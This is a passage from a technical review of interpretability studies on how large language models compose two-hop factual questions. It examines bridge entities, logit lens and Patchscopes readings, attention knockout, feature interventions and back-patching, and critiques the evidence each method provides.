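|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 71% | 63% | 64% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 72% | 64% | 65% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 78% | 76% | 61% |

The first figure for the 7B model needs caution because it comes from the final layer, where the recall score is the model's chance of writing "Stevie" straight after "the singer of 'Superstition'". No later position can use a final-layer state, so this recall comes too late to help with the second hop. The 63 per cent for a changed relation comes from layer 20, which is early enough for the model to use what it recalls.

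The second-hop rates are also easy to overinterpret, because they measure only the direction of a change and not its size. Suppose the shift always helped when the model was using the bridge entity, and was otherwise equally likely to help or hurt. A rate of 64 per cent would then mean that the model used the bridge entity in only 28 per cent of prompts (28 + 72/2 = 64).

Both tests succeeded together in about 40 per cent of prompts, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. In the 7B model, the joint rate peaked at 46 per cent with a changed source entity and 38 per cent with a changed relation. But two unrelated events with rates of 70 and 60 per cent would both occur 42 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.6). The joint rate is therefore not evidence that success on the first hop makes success on the second more likely.

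Results vary widely between types of question. Yang and colleagues report strong evidence that the model uses the two-hop pathway in more than 80 per cent of prompts for up to 23 per cent of types. However, their threshold for this count was lower, requiring both tests to succeed together in 64 per cent of prompts, the product of two 80 per cent rates. In the 70B model, 12 of the 52 types passed with a changed source entity and nine with a changed relation. One type, which asks for the national anthem of a country identified by its president, passed in all three models and both versions of the test.

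Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second. The number of types with a second-hop rate above 80 per cent fell from ten in the 7B model to five in the 70B. Yang and colleagues suggest this could explain why the compositionality gap of GPT-3 models did not shrink with size. They also warn that their test may underestimate latent reasoning, because it follows one pathway and changes one layer at a time.

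### Erasing the bridge entity

A small increase in recall shows how the answer responds to more of the bridge entity, but removing the entity is a more direct test of whether the answer depends on it. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, tried this at the last position of 1,000 two-hop questions from MQuAKE. Their method works through the output matrix W:

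1. Take the hidden state h after one layer and calculate its score for every token, v = hW.
2. Copy this list of scores, but give the tokens of the bridge entity's name the lowest score on it. Call the new list v*.
3. Find the hidden state h* whose scores come closest to v*, and continue the run from there.
4. Measure how far the probability of the correct answer has fallen.

The third step uses W⁺, an approximate inverse of the output matrix:

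h* = h + (v* − v) W⁺

Usually no hidden state can match the new list exactly, because in LLaMA 2 7B h has 4,096 numbers while v* contains 32,000 scores. For a name with a single token, the formula lowers the score by only about 13 per cent of the intended amount, on average across the vocabulary (4,096 / 32,000), and it slightly changes the scores of other tokens. Even a partial reduction can make a token far less probable, but "erasing" is too strong a word. Li and colleagues added a step that restores the answer's own score if the edit lowers it directly.

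In both LLaMA 2 7B and OpenAlpaca 3B, the edit at layers 15 to 20 made the correct answer less probable. Lowering the scores of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect at any layer. For LLaMA 2 7B, layers 15 to 20 include the average layers at which Biran and colleagues, using Patchscopes, first found the bridge entity and the answer at the last position.

This is evidence that the answer depends on the bridge entity, but it doesn't show how strongly. Before averaging, Li and colleagues set all negative effects to zero and rescaled each question's results to run from 0 to 1. Their figures therefore show the layers where the edit mattered most, but not how much probability the answer lost.

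The random tokens are also a lenient comparison. A random token usually has a low score already, so pushing it to the bottom changes the hidden state less than pushing down a high-scoring name. A fairer test would be to lower the score of another singer whose name scores about as high as Lennon's.

The edit also removes only what the logit lens can decode, and the lens often misses entities in early layers. The model may therefore still use the bridge entity before layer 15, even if the edit has no effect there.

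### Blocking attention to the source

Attention knockout, the technique that Biran and colleagues used to block the last position from attending to the source position, removes a connection instead of an entity. Attention gives each earlier position j a score and converts the scores into weights:

weight(j) = exp(score(j)) / Σ exp(score(k))

The sum covers all the positions that the last position can attend to. Setting one score to minus infinity makes its weight zero, so nothing passes directly from that position to the last one in that layer. If the model then stops giving the correct answer, the blocked layers must have carried information required for that answer.

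That something need not be Lennon, because a shortcut would also depend on which song the question was about. Liu and colleagues' noise interventions have a similar limitation.

The combined detection rate of 78 to 97 per cent is even weaker evidence. It comes from three tests, and only the blocking test changes the model's computation. The other two show that the bridge entity can be decoded at the last position. In Pythia 6.9B, for example, the combined rate was 96.5 per cent, but Patchscopes alone found the bridge entity at the last position in 75 per cent of the same questions. Readers can't tell from the combined rate how often blocking attention had an effect.

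The rates were about as high for questions the models got wrong, at 71 to 95 per cent, and in three of the six models they were higher than for correct answers. This is partly because any change in the generated text counted as an effect of blocking when the original answer was wrong. Still, a high combined rate can't show that a model is using the bridge entity successfully.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

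*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced a two-hop question through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Dallas is the source entity, Texas is the bridge entity and Austin is the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues first built a second model that copies Haiku's attention patterns and imitates its MLPs with 30 million features. A feature is a unit that is active only in certain contexts and often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They used this model to draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly active features raise one another's activation and the score of the final answer. They then grouped related features by hand.

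The graph contained these connections:

- The Dallas features activate the Texas features.
- The features for "capital" activate others that promote the names of capital cities.
- Together, the Texas features and the capital-promoting features raise the probability of "Austin".
- The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly, without going through Texas.

The last connection is a shortcut, so both kinds of processing can contribute to the same answer. The model can memorise an association between two Texan cities and still work out the state.

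The graph describes an imitation of Haiku, which can differ from the original, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting it to minus two times its original activity. Without intervention, Haiku gave "Austin" a probability of 98 per cent. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that inhibiting the Dallas features also turned off the Texas features, and the most probable answers became the capitals of other states, Albany (34 per cent) and Sacramento (33 per cent).

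Inhibiting either the Texas features or the capital-promoting features reduced the probability of "Austin" to 6 per cent or less. The Dallas features stayed at about full strength, so their direct connection to the answer wasn't enough to produce it. However, setting features to minus two times their original activity doesn't just remove Texas but pushes the model away from it, so the direct connection might contribute more in an ordinary run than this test suggests.

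Lindsey and colleagues then inhibited the Texas features and activated the features for another place. They had identified those features with a matching prompt, such as one with Oakland instead of Dallas for California.

| Place that replaced Texas | City in the matching prompt | Strength of the new features | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
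| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

Each swap led to the matching capital. This is strong evidence for the second claim, because a random disturbance is very unlikely to turn "Austin" into "Constantinople". It also suggests that Haiku can look up the capital of whatever place is substituted for Texas. Places other than US states needed a much stronger intervention, perhaps because, as Lindsey and colleagues suggest, their features fit less naturally into the computation for this prompt.

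All these tests use one prompt, chosen because the method worked on it. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The example shows that a commercial model can answer this way, but not how often it does.

### Swapping bridge entities in other models

Gurnee and colleagues used a larger set of 50 two-hop prompts, including the question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. They swapped the strengths of two Jacobian lens directions and left the rest of each hidden state unchanged. Swapping "spider" and "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. The answer that matched the new entity became the most probable for 54 per cent of prompts in Claude Haiku 4.5, and for 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

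A swap like this might work only because the "ant" direction contains some of the direction for "6", so that the swap inserts the answer along with the bridge entity. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared it with a direct swap of the answers, "8" for "6", at different depths. If the bridge swap worked only by inserting the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The bridge swap took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier, which suggests that the model uses the bridge entity before it has computed the answer.

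They also tested whether the part of the representation that the lens can decode affects the answer. Using 90 prompts, they split each bridge entity's probe into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The decodable part accounts for little of the probe's variance, but swapping it produced the matching answer in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for swapping the remainder. When they held the decodable part at its original value, the figure for the remainder fell to 6 per cent. In these models, then, most of a bridge entity's effect on the answer comes from the part that the lens can decode into words.

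The success rates don't estimate how often the models use a bridge entity on two-hop questions in general, because the experiments used prompts whose intermediate concept was already known to appear in the lens. A swap may also fail because the model used another route or because the direction represented the entity poorly. In a related test with concepts named in the prompt, swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. A failed swap on a question about Nikola Tesla's age at death would therefore be weak evidence that the model didn't use the number.

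*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) applied similar swaps to models that process images as well as text, and its results show why the new answer has to match the new entity. When the prompt showed the Canadian flag, swapping the country changed the answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". In another case, replacing Denmark with Jamaica changed the airport code from CPH (Copenhagen) to SIN (Singapore), when the matching code would have been KIN (Kingston). The answer depended on the country in both cases, but the model completed the chain correctly from the new country only in the first. Also swapping the capital city, the next intermediate step, gave better control over the answer.

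The effect of a swap also depends on when researchers make it. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studied a model that computes a series of extra hidden states before answering, instead of writing out its steps. The task was a short calculation with an intermediate result, not a lookup of facts. The paper took pairs of prompts with the same final input but different intermediate results, and copied a hidden state from one run into the other. At the start of the series, this produced the other prompt's answer in 90.1 per cent of cases, but by the fifth extra step the rate was only 0.5 per cent. A failed swap may therefore mean only that the model had already used the information. A successful swap is not conclusive either, because copying a whole hidden state may also copy the other prompt's answer.

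One way around this weakness is to swap between prompts that ask for different kinds of answer. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) uses such pairs to study two-hop puzzles that a model must solve from examples in its prompt. One alternative prompt links EPFL, a university in Switzerland, to 41, the country's dialling code. If the original prompt asks for a capital city, a swap that transferred only the bridge entity, Switzerland, should make the model answer "Bern", which is the answer to neither prompt. A swap that transferred a finished answer should produce "41".

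Artificial facts allow even tighter control. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* studies models trained on questions with up to four hops. It pairs each question with another that has the same entities at every hop except a chosen one, so any effect of copying a hidden state between the two can be traced to the entity at that hop. Such pairs are rare among real facts, because a different performer usually has a different spouse.

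### Answers that survive without the first hop

*Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) found signs that models don't always need the first hop. The paper looks for circuits, the sets of model components that account for a particular answer. It also reports that components from single-hop circuits appear in the circuits for multi-hop questions, which fits the idea that a model answers a combined question by reusing its single-hop lookups.

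However, models in the paper, including TinyLlama, could still answer some questions correctly when the prompt left out the first hop and gave only the source entity and the second relation. Biran and colleagues used a similar deletion to filter out shortcuts.

Removing the first relation changed the prompt but not the facts stored in the model's weights. As with that filter, the model might have filled in the missing relation and found the bridge entity anyway. Even if it took a shortcut with the shorter prompt, it may have used the bridge entity with the full one. The result shows that the model can answer correctly without the first relation in the prompt, which is a reason to doubt that it uses the bridge entity every time it answers correctly.

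Gurnee and colleagues made a broader edit, removing the ten most active Jacobian lens directions at every position across a band of layers. The model could still write fluently and recall single facts, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. This supports the claim that multi-step answers normally depend on concepts that the lens can decode. But the removed concepts may include the relation or the type of answer as well as the bridge entity, so the result can't show how much a particular answer depends on the bridge entity alone.

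## Where does the computation fail when both facts are known?

A model may know that Mozart's mother was Maria and that Maria's spouse was Leopold, yet complete "Mozart's mother's spouse is" with "Maria", with "Constanze" (Mozart's own wife) or with an unrelated name. Researchers have proposed four explanations for such composition failures:

- The model identifies Maria only after the layers that could look up her spouse.
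- Maria is missing from the hidden states where the model needs her, or appears there too faintly or too late.
- The model finds both Maria and Leopold but gives Maria the higher score.
- The full question doesn't make the model recall Leopold strongly enough, or the upper layers don't extract him.

### Does the bridge entity arrive later in failures?

The first explanation, Biran and colleagues' late-hop hypothesis, predicts a difference in timing that the other explanations don't require. For their prompt "The spouse of the mother of Mozart is", Maria should appear at "Mozart" in later layers when the model fails than when it succeeds. The table shows how often Patchscopes found each entity and the average layer where it first did so.

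| Model | Bridge at source, correct | Bridge at source, incorrect | Answer at last position, correct | Answer at last position, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 56%, layer 8.9 | 41%, layer 9.1 | 73%, layer 16.2 | 47%, layer 17.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 49%, layer 7.7 | 48%, layer 7.4 | 71%, layer 16.9 | 33%, layer 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 46%, layer 8.9 | 46%, layer 11.9 | 74%, layer 13.5 | 40%, layer 17.2 |
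| LLaMA 3 70B | 63%, layer 27.1 | 57%, layer 29.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 | 50%, layer 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75%, layer 5.4 | 78%, layer 4.9 | 80%, layer 14.1 | 65%, layer 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B | 73%, layer 5.0 | 61%, layer 6.3 | 77%, layer 13.5 | 52%, layer 17.2 |

LLaMA 3 8B best fits the prediction of a late first hop. Patchscopes detected the bridge entity equally often in successes and failures, but three layers later in the failures. In LLaMA 2 7B the delay is only 0.2 layers, and in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge entity appears slightly earlier in the failures. A late first hop, at least as measured by Patchscopes, is therefore not a general feature of composition failures.

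Delays could still cause some failures without showing up in the averages. The averages exclude every question in which Patchscopes never found the bridge, including more than half of the failures in LLaMA 3 8B. The last layer at which a model can look up a fact may also vary from fact to fact. If a model could look up Maria's spouse only in layers 5 to 8, but Lennon's in layers 5 to 15, identifying each person at layer 9 would be too late for Maria but early enough for Lennon. Back-patching avoids comparing different facts by rerunning the same question with a hidden state moved to an earlier layer.

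The second hop shows a larger and more consistent difference. In every model, the answer was decodable at the last position 15 to 38 percentage points less often in the failures than in the successes. In LLaMA 2 13B, the first hop looks almost the same in both groups, but the answer was decodable in 71 per cent of successes and only 33 per cent of failures. The problem in that model seems to occur after it has found the bridge.

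Some drop is expected, since the model gets these questions wrong. More surprisingly, Patchscopes still found the correct answer in 33 to 65 per cent of the failures. The original run may have reached the answer but ranked another word higher, or the second run of Patchscopes may have completed the hop itself.

Biran and colleagues also suggest that the model may pass information on before finishing the first hop. In LLaMA 3 8B's correct answers, the bridge appears at layer 8.9 on average, and the first sign of a transfer to the last position comes at layer 10.2. In its failures the order reverses, with the transfer at layer 7.5 and the bridge at layer 11.9. LLaMA 2 7B and LLaMA 3 70B show the same reversal, but the other three models don't.

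This would be a different fault from running out of layers, because information would move from "Mozart" to the last position before the state at "Mozart" represented Maria. However, the test was looser for failures, since it counted any change in the generated text, so it could detect a transfer at an earlier layer even if the model worked the same way in both cases.

### A missing, faint or late bridge

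Li and colleagues used the logit lens on LLaMA 2 7B to look for the bridge entity at the last position. For comparison, they read the same position when the model answered only the second hop, as in "The head of state of France is". They described three types of error, one with two variants, and counted them in 200 two-hop examples from MQuAKE.

| Error type | Share | Question, with the bridge in brackets | Correct answer | Model's answer | Bridge in the logit lens |
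|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | 15% | Nationality of the performer of "I Feel Love" (Donna Summer) | United States | United Kingdom or Italy | Never emerges |
| Incomplete reasoning | 36% | Head of state of the country where the artist ORLAN is a citizen (France) | Emmanuel Macron | France | Emerges in the middle layers, but too weakly |
| Hasty answer I | 14% | Capital of the country where "Work from Home" originated (United States) | Washington, D.C. | Los Angeles or New York | Emerges only at the last layer |
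| Hasty answer II | 12% | Home country of the sport associated with Giorgio Chinaglia (association football) | England | Italy | Emerges, but much more weakly than in the second hop alone |

For the question about Mozart's mother, distortion might produce an unrelated man's name, and incomplete reasoning would produce "Maria". The first kind of hasty answer might be someone close to Maria, such as her daughter Nannerl. The second kind would be "Constanze", because the model would apply "spouse" directly to Mozart.

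Li and colleagues tested this last explanation on the footballer Giorgio Chinaglia, who was known as an Italian. They asked the model for "the home country of Giorgio Chinaglia", leaving out the sport. The logit lens readings for "Italy" changed across the layers in a similar way to those for the full question, which suggests that the model had taken a shortcut to the wrong answer.

This account predicts that each kind of wrong answer has its own pattern in the hidden states. The late-hop hypothesis describes only the pattern in which the bridge emerges too late. The published curves cover one example of each error type, so the percentages measure how common the errors are, not how often the matching pattern occurs. The four shares add up to only 77 per cent.

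The logit lens may also miss a bridge entity that the model is using. Shi tested it on 1,302 facts about who wrote a work, all of which Qwen2.5 7B could answer. At the position where the model states the fact, the lens ranked the author among the top ten tokens for 78 per cent of the facts. At the bridge position, it did so for at most 0.1 per cent in layers 8 to 26, yet the model combined about half of its facts correctly in two-hop questions. Li and colleagues read the last position, so these rates don't apply directly to their results, but a flat curve for "Donna Summer" may mean only that the model was not close to writing her name.

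The model may also lose the second relation. *CaKE* (2025), which introduces a method for changing facts in a model's weights, describes an edit that changed the citizenship of the American baseball player Eddie Mathews to the United Kingdom, so that the correct answer to a two-hop question became "London". It reports that both the bridge entity and the second relation were more prominent at the last position after its own edit than after edits by two other methods, which failed. This is a single case, but the answer "Los Angeles" above could have a similar cause, since it fits the United States but not "capital".

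### When the bridge entity beats the answer

Yu and colleagues studied the possessive wording, using 568 questions in which the source, the bridge and the answer are all people. They compared how highly Llama 2 7B ranked three candidates:

| Candidate | Example | Ranked highest |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | Leopold | 52.3% |
| The bridge entity | Maria | 42.4% |
| The second relation applied to the source | Constanze | 5.3% |

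The bridge entity therefore accounts for 89 per cent of the errors in this comparison (42.4 out of 47.7). Its share of all errors may be lower, because the comparison leaves out every other wrong name.

Yu and colleagues explain the errors by what happens at the word "mother". The hidden states there are the same as in "Mozart's mother is", so the upper layers prepare "Maria" as an answer. At around layer 28, attention at the last position takes in these late features, which have two effects:

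1. They raise the score of "Maria" directly.
2. They activate what layers 28 to 31 store about Maria's spouse, which raises the score of "Leopold".

The late features directly raise the score of "Maria" more than they raise the score of "Leopold", the right answer. Suppose "Leopold" has a score of 10 and "Maria" a score of 9 before these features arrive. If the features add 2 to "Leopold" and 4 to "Maria", the scores become 12 and 13, and the model now gives the wrong answer, with "Maria" about 2.7 times as likely as "Leopold". If features of Maria had reached the lower layers, they could have activated far more of the model's stored information about her, which Yu and colleagues place in layers 7 to 20.

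Yu and colleagues found in three models that the late features at "mother" have more influence in failures than in successes, as the competition account predicts. Under the late-hop hypothesis, we would instead expect the last position to get too little from "mother" in time to use it. With activation patching, the "mother" position accounted for 1.7 per cent of the measured importance in Llama 2 7B's correct answers and 5.4 per cent in its failures. The figures were 5.0 and 18.0 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, and 11.2 and 21.5 per cent in Llama 3.2 3B. Logit flow showed the same trend, with a rise from 6.4 to 32.2 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B.

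Part of this difference may come from the method, at least for logit flow, which traces the word the model predicts. That word is "Leopold" in a success but "Maria" in one of these failures, and the place where the model works out "Maria" would naturally contribute more to "Maria" than to "Leopold". The result explains where the wrong answer came from, but it doesn't show that the model would have answered "Leopold" without those late features.

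Blocking the late features on questions the model gets wrong would be a more direct test. If competition is the cause, "Leopold" should sometimes become the top-ranked answer. Shi's attention-blocking test covered only questions the models answered correctly. Llama 3 8B still gave 95 per cent of those answers when the block began at layer 18 of 32. Late attention to the bridge thus seems largely unnecessary when the model succeeds, which is consistent with the low importance Yu and colleagues measured for correct answers. It is still unknown whether this attention does harm when the model fails.

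### Weak recall of the later facts

The explanation from Liu and colleagues puts less weight on when the bridge entity appears. They argue that knowing a fact in isolation doesn't guarantee that a longer question will bring it to mind as strongly. A model may recall Leopold easily after "Maria's spouse is", but only faintly after "Mozart's mother's spouse is". They identify two faults in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B:

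- The early layers don't recall the later entities strongly enough, especially at the last position.
- Attention in the upper layers doesn't extract the answer strongly enough, so the answer is no easier to decode than the bridge entities, or even harder.

The evidence for the first fault comes from Patchscopes, which decoded later entities less often in the incorrect groups than in the correct ones. Liu and colleagues also compared hidden states in each multi-hop question with those in its single-hop questions. The states were less similar when the model failed than when it succeeded, and this difference was larger for later hops. The late-hop hypothesis doesn't require this weakness in the early layers, and under the competition account an answer can be recalled quite well and still lose to a competing one.

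For questions with a missing fact, Patchscopes found the first bridge entity at the source position much less often than for either of the other groups. This suggests that composition failures are not just cases of missing knowledge that the single-hop tests failed to detect.

However, the similarity test can't distinguish weak recall from late recall. Liu and colleagues compared only states from the same layer, because states from different layers were generally much less similar. Suppose a model recalls Maria's marriage at layer 10 in the single-hop question and at layer 20 in the two-hop question. The states at layer 10 would differ, and the test would suggest weak recall, even if the model recalled the fact just as strongly at layer 20.

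The evidence for weak extraction is also close to a restatement of the failure. If the upper layers had made "Leopold" clearly dominant at the last position, the model would probably have answered correctly. Finding that "Leopold" isn't dominant narrows down where the problem becomes visible but doesn't identify its cause. We would see the same result if "Maria" appeared only in late layers or if its own score was too high.

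### Which explanations are compatible?

In both the late-hop and competition accounts, information about the bridge reaches the last position after the layers that could have made best use of it. Biran and colleagues suggest that the remaining layers may lack the fact needed for the second hop, whereas Yu and colleagues find that these layers have some of it but raise the bridge's score more than the answer's. Yu and colleagues therefore describe their results as partly in line with the late-hop hypothesis.

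Competition and incomplete reasoning both explain why LLaMA 2 7B might answer "Maria", but the bridge entity is too strong in the first account and too weak in the second. The accounts are compatible if they concern different layers. Maria's representation could be too weak in the middle layers to trigger the lookup of her spouse, then too strong near the top, where the model chooses a word. Shi similarly distinguishes an entity that the model is about to output from one that a later hop can use. After the models were fine-tuned on new facts, 25 to 56 per cent of their errors on questions that used those facts named the bridge entity.

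Weak recall could result from any of these problems. A model that identifies Maria late, or only faintly, is unlikely to recall Leopold. Liu and colleagues' account adds to the other explanations only where recall is weak even though the bridge entity is clear and appears early enough. LLaMA 2 13B may be such a case, since Patchscopes shows no difference in its bridge entities between successes and failures. The four accounts can't all describe the main cause of every failure, but they can describe different failures of one model, or successive stages of the same failure.

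Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of the questions. In the form with "of", the model has already read "spouse" by the time it can identify Maria, so it should be less likely to prepare her name as an answer. This source of competition is therefore specific to the possessive form. Models also name the bridge entity in questions with "of", though, as in the ORLAN example and the others that Li and colleagues give. The rate for Yu and colleagues may also have been raised by using only questions about people, since "Maria" is a person's name, as the answer must be, whereas "France" can't be a head of state.

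The choice of model also matters, but it can't explain all the differences between the accounts, because three of them draw on LLaMA 2 7B. In that model, Patchscopes detected the bridge entity in 41 per cent of failures and 56 per cent of successes, at almost the same layer in both. This fits a missing or weak bridge entity better than one that appears too late. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity was equally common in both groups but appeared later in the failures, which fits the late-hop hypothesis. Liu and colleagues attribute failures in the same model to weak recall.

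The reading methods also differ. Patchscopes could recover Maria from a hidden state in which the logit lens showed no sign of her, and neither reading would be wrong. None of the four studies applied Patchscopes, the logit lens and logit flow to the same set of failures, so it isn't clear how often the three methods would give the same diagnosis for the same question.

Another insertion experiment by Shi helps to estimate how many failures a faulty bridge could explain. Shi inserted a new named entity early enough for the second hop to use it. Unedited versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B then gave the answer matching that entity on 68, 57 and 58 per cent of 213 questions. Without the insertion, they answered 51, 43 and 45 per cent correctly from their own facts. The two sets of scores depend on different second facts, because the inserted entity was not the original bridge.

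When asked about the second facts directly, the models answered 86 to 91 per cent correctly. On multi-hop questions, their accuracy was at least 18 percentage points lower, even when the bridge was clear in suitable layers. A late or missing bridge can't explain this shortfall. Possible explanations are weak recall, competition, and the gap in the upper layers' training that *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports.

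## Can a hidden state moved to an earlier layer repair the answer?

A model may fail the Imagine question because a representation of John Lennon forms only after the layers that could look up his spouse. If so, copying the hidden state that represents him into an earlier layer should help. Biran and colleagues tested this prediction of the late-hop hypothesis with a method they call back-patching. Across six models, at least one copy produced the right answer for 32 to 66 per cent of composition failures. The models could therefore reach many of these answers with their existing weights. But the researchers tried hundreds of copies for each question and counted any success, so the results don't establish that a second lookup produced the answers.

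### How back-patching works

The method runs the same prompt twice:

1. Run "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and record the hidden state at one position after layer s.
2. Run the prompt again, and overwrite the state at the same position after an earlier layer t with the recorded one.
3. Let the layers above t process the new state, and let the model generate its answer.

With h(i, l) for the hidden state at position i after layer l, the second step is:

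h(i, t) ← h(i, s), where t < s

Layers t + 1 to s process the information at the patched position a second time. The invented 32-layer model first represents Lennon at layer 18 but can retrieve facts about him only in layers 5 to 15. Copying the state at "Imagine" from layer 18 into layer 4 sends Lennon's representation through all the layers that hold those facts, and attention can then carry the result to "is". The information at "Imagine" passes through 46 layers in total, 18 before the copy and 28 after it.

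Back-patching doesn't change the model's weights or require researchers to know that the bridge entity is Lennon. If they patch the last position, they also don't need to know which words name the source entity. Yu and colleagues' back attention also gives lower layers access to upper-layer states, but it uses an extra module that needs training.

### Which failures it repaired

Biran and colleagues patched the source position and the last position in separate experiments. A model with L layers has L(L − 1)/2 pairs of source and target layers. The table shows the share of failures for which at least one pair gave the right answer.

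| Model | Failures tested | Possible layer pairs | Repaired at source position | Repaired at last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 351 | 496 | 41.0% | 42.5% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 413 | 780 | 32.4% | 36.1% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 371 | 496 | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 595 | 3,160 | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 496 | 66.3% | 56.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 630 | 63.2% | 61.8% |

The LLaMA models did better when the patch was at the last position, which Biran and colleagues take as a possible sign that more failures arise there. The evidence is thin, because the advantage was 31 questions in LLaMA 3 8B but only five in LLaMA 2 7B and three in LLaMA 3 70B, and both Pythia models did better at the source position.

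In LLaMA 2 13B, Biran and colleagues found that copying a hidden state at the last position succeeded most often when the state moved from an upper layer to a lower one. The late-hop hypothesis predicts this pattern, because the state must come from a layer after the bridge entity appears and must enter the model below the layers that can use that entity.

The results at the source position fit less well with the idea that the bridge entity arrives too late. The successful states there came mostly from lower layers, and copying into high layers never worked. Biran and colleagues suggest that these patches gave the model a better chance of resolving the first hop, which would be a different repair from bringing back a late bridge entity. Patchscopes had also found no such delay in this model's failures.

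Even at the last position, the pattern has another possible explanation. A state from an upper layer may already represent Yoko Ono, but too weakly for the model to output her name. Copying that state to an earlier layer would then let the remaining layers start with the answer partly represented, without any new lookup of Lennon's spouse. Liu and colleagues interpret back-patching similarly, as restoring knowledge about later hops that the early layers had recalled too weakly.

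Both explanations are consistent with the failure of patches to high target layers. A patch near the top leaves few layers in which the model could look anything up or in which a disturbance could change the answer.

### One success in 496 tries

Biran and colleagues counted a repair as successful if any tested choice of layers gave the known correct answer. A 32-layer model has 496 ways to pair a layer with an earlier one, so a question counts as repaired even if 495 of them fail.

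As with Patchscopes, small chances add up over many tries. If every pair of layers had the same independent chance of producing the right answer by accident, a chance of one in 940 would produce LLaMA 2 7B's 41 per cent at the source position. For LLaMA 3 70B, which has 3,160 pairs, a chance of about one in 3,700 would produce its 57 per cent. Neighbouring layers tend to produce similar answers, so the accidental rate would have to be higher than these figures to explain the results, but nobody can tell how much higher without measuring it.

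An accident here doesn't mean picking a name at random. Suppose "Yoko Ono" narrowly loses to "John Lennon" in the original run. Almost any disturbance that lowers the score of "John Lennon" a little more than that of "Yoko Ono" will correct the answer. The results by model are consistent with many near misses of this kind. Among the failures, Patchscopes found the right answer at the last position most often in Pythia 6.9B, Pythia 12B and LLaMA 3 70B, and back-patching repaired the same three models most often. (Patchscopes also counted any success among many tries, which could produce some of this agreement.)

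Biran and colleagues report a success rate of 100 per cent on questions that the models already answered correctly. This rate doesn't show that back-patching is harmless, because the same scoring rule counts a correct answer as preserved if one pair out of 496 leaves it intact, even if the other 495 spoil it. Some pairs hardly change anything. Copying from layer 11 into layer 10, for example, only repeats layer 11 at one position. To measure the harm, researchers would need to fix a pair and count how many correct answers it spoils.

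Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching is not yet a practical way to answer questions, because it works only for some pairs of layers. They suggest it could become practical if someone found an efficient way to choose the layers in advance.

### Controls that would identify a second lookup

Several comparisons could separate a real second lookup from the effect of many tries:

- Replace the recorded state with a random vector of the same magnitude, and try all the same layers. The share of failures corrected in this way shows how often a disturbance is enough.
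- Copy in a state from another prompt. A state from "The spouse of the performer of Heroes is" should lead the model to Iman, David Bowie's wife. If it leads to "Yoko Ono" as often as the original state does, the repair doesn't depend on Lennon.
- Choose one pair of layers using half of the questions, then apply it to the other half, including those the model already answers correctly. The result is a net change in accuracy.
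- Copy states upward, so that the patched position skips layers. Skipping can't add a lookup, so these repairs would need another explanation.

It would also help to know how many pairs work for each question. A repair that succeeds with 200 neighbouring pairs is much more convincing than one that works with a single isolated pair. Biran and colleagues' map for LLaMA 2 13B pools all successful patches, so a question repaired by many pairs counts many times.

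### Rerunning layers in a frozen model

Later work has tried some of these comparisons in a related setting. Researchers rerun or skip whole blocks of layers at every position, rather than moving one hidden state, and leave the model's weights unchanged. These studies use general benchmarks, not two-hop questions, so their results don't directly confirm or refute back-patching. But they show how much the outcome can depend on whether researchers choose the layers before or after seeing the answer.

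*Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2025) searched for a separate sequence of layers for each question, using the known answer to judge each attempt. The search found a sequence that produced the correct answer for more than 60 per cent of the questions the models had originally got wrong. The table shows accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, for four of the six models.

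| Model | Normal run | Skipping only | Repeating only | Skipping and repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 3B, base | 27.8% | 75.4% | 65.4% | 95.8% |
| LLaMA 3 8B, base | 45.6% | 89.2% | 73.2% | 95.8% |
| LLaMA 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 76.0% | 92.8% | 89.2% | 95.8% |
| OLMoE, base | 24.8% | 76.8% | 49.8% | 95.8% |

Skipping layers corrected more answers here than repeating them, even though skipping reduces computation. A correction found by a search that uses the right answer therefore doesn't imply that the model needed more layers. When the search could both skip and repeat layers, all six models reached exactly 95.8 per cent, although their normal scores ranged from 24.8 to 76.0 per cent. This suggests that the final score reflects the search more than the model. Ten random guesses among four options would include the right one 94 per cent of the time.

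Back-patching is less exposed to this problem, because the model must answer a two-hop question with a name and has no short list to choose from. On harder mathematics questions, repeating sometimes did better than skipping, so extra computation may help with some tasks.

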